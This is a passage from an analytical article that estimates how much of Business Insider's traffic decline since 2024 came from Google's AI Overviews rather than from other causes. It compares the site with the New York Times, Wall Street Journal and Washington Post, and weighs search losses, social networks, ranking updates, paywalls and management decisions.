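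Chartbeat found a much smaller decline. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* reports that average weekly page views across all Chartbeat's publishers fell by 6% between 2024 and 2025, and calls a drop of that size normal. Chartbeat averages whole years and covers thousands of sites worldwide, whereas Tobitt compared single months at large American ones. The 37% figure is closer to Business Insider's situation, but it doesn't show how much publishers normally lose.

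Chartbeat found that page views from search engines fell over two years by 60% at small publishers, 47% at medium-sized ones and 22% at large ones. Axios suggests that well-known brands with direct relationships to readers are better protected. Chartbeat counts any site with more than 100,000 page views a day as large. Business Insider had about a million American visits a day in June 2026, so it belongs in the large group, which had the smallest percentage decline.

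### How much of the decline came through search

Tobitt also found that visits from search to the 50 biggest American sites fell by 42% between July 2024 and July 2026. Press Gazette's *Top 50 English-language news sites in the world in April* gives the same figure for 64 publishers since AI Overviews launched, though the two groups may overlap.

Search supplied an average of 32% of visits in July 2024, so its contribution to the total decline is:

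**share of visits from search × fall in search visits = 32% × 42% = about 13 percentage points**

Search therefore accounts for 13 of the 37 points, or slightly more than a third. The other 24 points came from visits that did not start with a search, such as direct visits and links on social networks. For every 100 visits in July 2024, the change was roughly this:

| Source of visits | July 2024 | July 2026 | Change |
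|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Search | 32 | 19 | −42% |
| Everything else | 68 | 44 | −35% |
| Total | 100 | 63 | −37% |

Search visits fell only a little faster than other visits, but they should have fallen much faster if AI answers in search were the main cause of the decline. At the ten biggest sites, search visits fell 31% in two years, almost the same as total visits. Over three years, those sites lost 18% of all visits but only 11% of visits from search.

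Even the 13 points include losses unrelated to AI, because people who lose interest in the news after an election also search for it less. If search visits had fallen by 35%, like all other visits, 21 of the original 100 visits would still have come from search instead of 19. On that assumption, causes specific to search removed only about two of the original 100 visits.

That is probably too low, because AI may also have caused some of the fall in other visits. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews reduced clicks across all searches by about 16%. The same reduction would remove about five of the 32 visits from search.

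The 32% is also an average that gives every site equal weight, and search's share of visits varies widely between sites. Search supplied about 24% of CNN's visits in July 2024. In July 2026 it supplied 15% of The Wall Street Journal's and 36% of The Guardian's. If search's share of all the visits was 25%, it would account for about 10 of the 37 points.

Chatbots could raise the estimate, because someone who asks ChatGPT about the economy may no longer go directly to a news site. That loss would appear in the table under "everything else". But in a 2025 survey, only 9% of American adults said they got news from chatbots often or sometimes, and 75% said they never did, according to Pew Research Center's *Washington Post implements mass layoffs* (2026). More people may get news from chatbots now, and the survey didn't cover the career and money advice that Business Insider also publishes.

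### What AI Overviews could have cost Business Insider

Business Insider depended on Google much more than the average site. Google supplied about 60% of its traffic around the time AI Overviews launched, so the same loss of clicks would have done more damage.

Suppose the site had 100 American visits in June 2024, 60 of them from Google. A 16% reduction in the Google visits would remove about 10. Agarwal and Sen found a 38% reduction on searches that show an AI Overview, so if every Google visit began with a search that now shows one, the site would lose 23. Its American visits fell by more than half in the two years to June 2026. AI Overviews would explain between a fifth and just under half of a loss of 50 visits.

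The estimate is rough because Google's 60% may include visits from Discover, where people read suggested articles without searching, and because it leaves out chatbots. But it shows that AI Overviews could have drawn a large number of readers away from Business Insider without causing most of the decline.

Heavy dependence on Google does not explain why Business Insider's traffic fell further than that of other sites. If 60% of its visits had come from search, and search visits had fallen by 42% and other visits by 35%, as they did elsewhere, it would have lost about 39% of its traffic, only two percentage points more than the average for the 50 sites. The gap between Business Insider's fall and that of the other sites is probably larger than it looks, because Tobitt's figure for Business Insider starts in June 2024, before July's rush of news.

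Business Insider's articles may have been easier for AI to replace than those of the average news site. Forbes, which also publishes a lot of business advice, lost 50% of its visits in the year to July 2025, the steepest fall among the 50 biggest American sites. But Forbes had grown very quickly in 2024, so it had more search traffic to lose.

### Social networks, rankings and changing habits

Business Insider lost most of its traffic from social networks too early for that loss to explain the recent fall. Its visits from Facebook were already 80% lower in August 2023 than a year before, so losing the rest would probably have made little difference to the total. Baesler's reference to social platforms fairly describes how the old business model failed, but it explains little of what happened after 2024.

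Social networks may still take readers in another way, by giving people reasons not to visit news sites at all. Tobitt lists audiences' shift towards social media and individual creators among the changes of the past three years. Visits to newsletters on Substack rose 179% in that time, to 95.9 million a month in the United States, about three times Business Insider's total. The count excludes newsletters that use their own web addresses. Substack's visits from search also rose by almost 300%, so Google was still sending some sites many more readers than before.

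Google's ranking changes can likewise help one site and hurt another. Brooker (2026) reports in *Biggest UK local newsbrands* that local news sites owned by the British newspaper company Reach suffered most after algorithm changes in 2026. Rijo reported that The New York Times had the largest gain in the United States on an index of search rankings after an update Google completed on 8 April. Changes like these mostly move clicks between sites, so they explain differences between publishers better than a fall across the industry. Business Insider's low figure for June came two months after the update, but the timing alone does not show that the update caused it.

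Barry Adams, a search consultant, called AI the "obvious scapegoat" for the industry's losses. He believes that news traffic probably peaked in 2024, that publishers are now competing for a limited number of clicks, and that paywalls and changing habits make this harder, Search Engine Land reported. Adams is paid to help publishers do better in search, so he has an interest in persuading them that they still can. But the large fall in visits that did not come from search supports his view.

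Loss of interest in news after the election is a weaker explanation for the drop in Business Insider's traffic than for the drop in CNN's. Business Insider's visits were already falling in October 2024, when the election was bringing most other sites more readers.

A weak advertising market could reduce revenue but not visits, and it may have contributed to the April 2023 layoffs. But advertisers were still buying space on news sites in the third quarter of 2026, when The New York Times increased its digital advertising revenue by 12%, to $109.9 million. That was less than the Times had forecast, and a growing site with wealthy readers attracts advertisers more easily than a shrinking one.

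### The New York Times and The Washington Post

The New York Times had 684.7 million visits worldwide in October 2026, 11% more than a year earlier. It was the only one of the ten biggest English-language news sites to grow, and one of only ten in the top 50. Its publisher added 420,000 digital subscribers in the third quarter and partly credited its coverage of the midterm elections.

The Wall Street Journal, a closer competitor to Business Insider, has also done well. It had 67.6 million American visits in July 2026, 11% more than three years earlier, and even its visits from search rose 4%. Business news can therefore still attract readers when Google shows AI answers.

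Both newspapers have many subscribers, who have already paid and have a reason to return without a search engine. That supports Baesler's plan, but it does not mean that selling subscriptions protects a site's traffic. A publication that people seek out will probably keep its visitors and also sell subscriptions more easily, so Business Insider would have to win that loyalty first.

The Washington Post also has many subscribers, and it cut about a third of its staff in February 2026. Pew Research Center reported that Matt Murray, the executive editor, blamed several factors, including a steep decline in online traffic as generative AI spread. The newspaper's online visits had fallen 40% in the year to July 2025.

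Critics of those layoffs also blamed The Washington Post's owner, Jeff Bezos. In October 2024 he had stopped the paper's editorial board from endorsing Kamala Harris for president, and many subscribers reportedly cancelled. Readers who cancelled in protest probably visit the site less often, so the Post's traffic figures reflect his decision as well as any effect of AI.

### The company's own decisions

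The Insider Union has blamed the company's leaders for the layoffs since May 2025, and the traffic figures give it some support. Business Insider's steep fall began in a month when most competitors were growing. Over two years it lost more than half of its American visits, while the biggest sites lost 37%. If it had lost visits at the same rate as those sites, it would have kept 63 of every 100. It kept fewer than 50, which is at least a fifth less.

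One possible reason is the strict paywall that Darcy blamed, most of which the company has since removed. Other publishers' experience with paywalls is mixed. The BBC's visits fell 15% in July 2025, the month it tried a paywall in the United States, while CNN's stayed level in October 2024, when it introduced one.

Other traffic losses were deliberate, since the company gave up entertainment subjects and sensational headlines. That would have been sensible if the remaining readers had bought enough subscriptions to make up for the lost visits, but subscriptions and revenue both fell.

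The union's case is weaker for the years before 2024, when Business Insider lost search visits at about the same rate as HuffPost and The Washington Post. But better management might have made the company less dependent on Google and Facebook while advertising income was still high. Blodget's 2020 plan for a billion monthly visitors went in the opposite direction.

Business Insider could settle much of the argument by publishing its monthly visits from each source since 2022, the number of articles it published, and the dates of its paywall changes. If visits from Google fell mainly for articles that answer simple questions, AI answers would be the likely cause. If the fall began when the company introduced the paywall, or if direct visits fell just as much, that would suggest the company's own decisions were the cause. In September, Baesler showed staff internal figures on search traffic,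 but the company has not released them.
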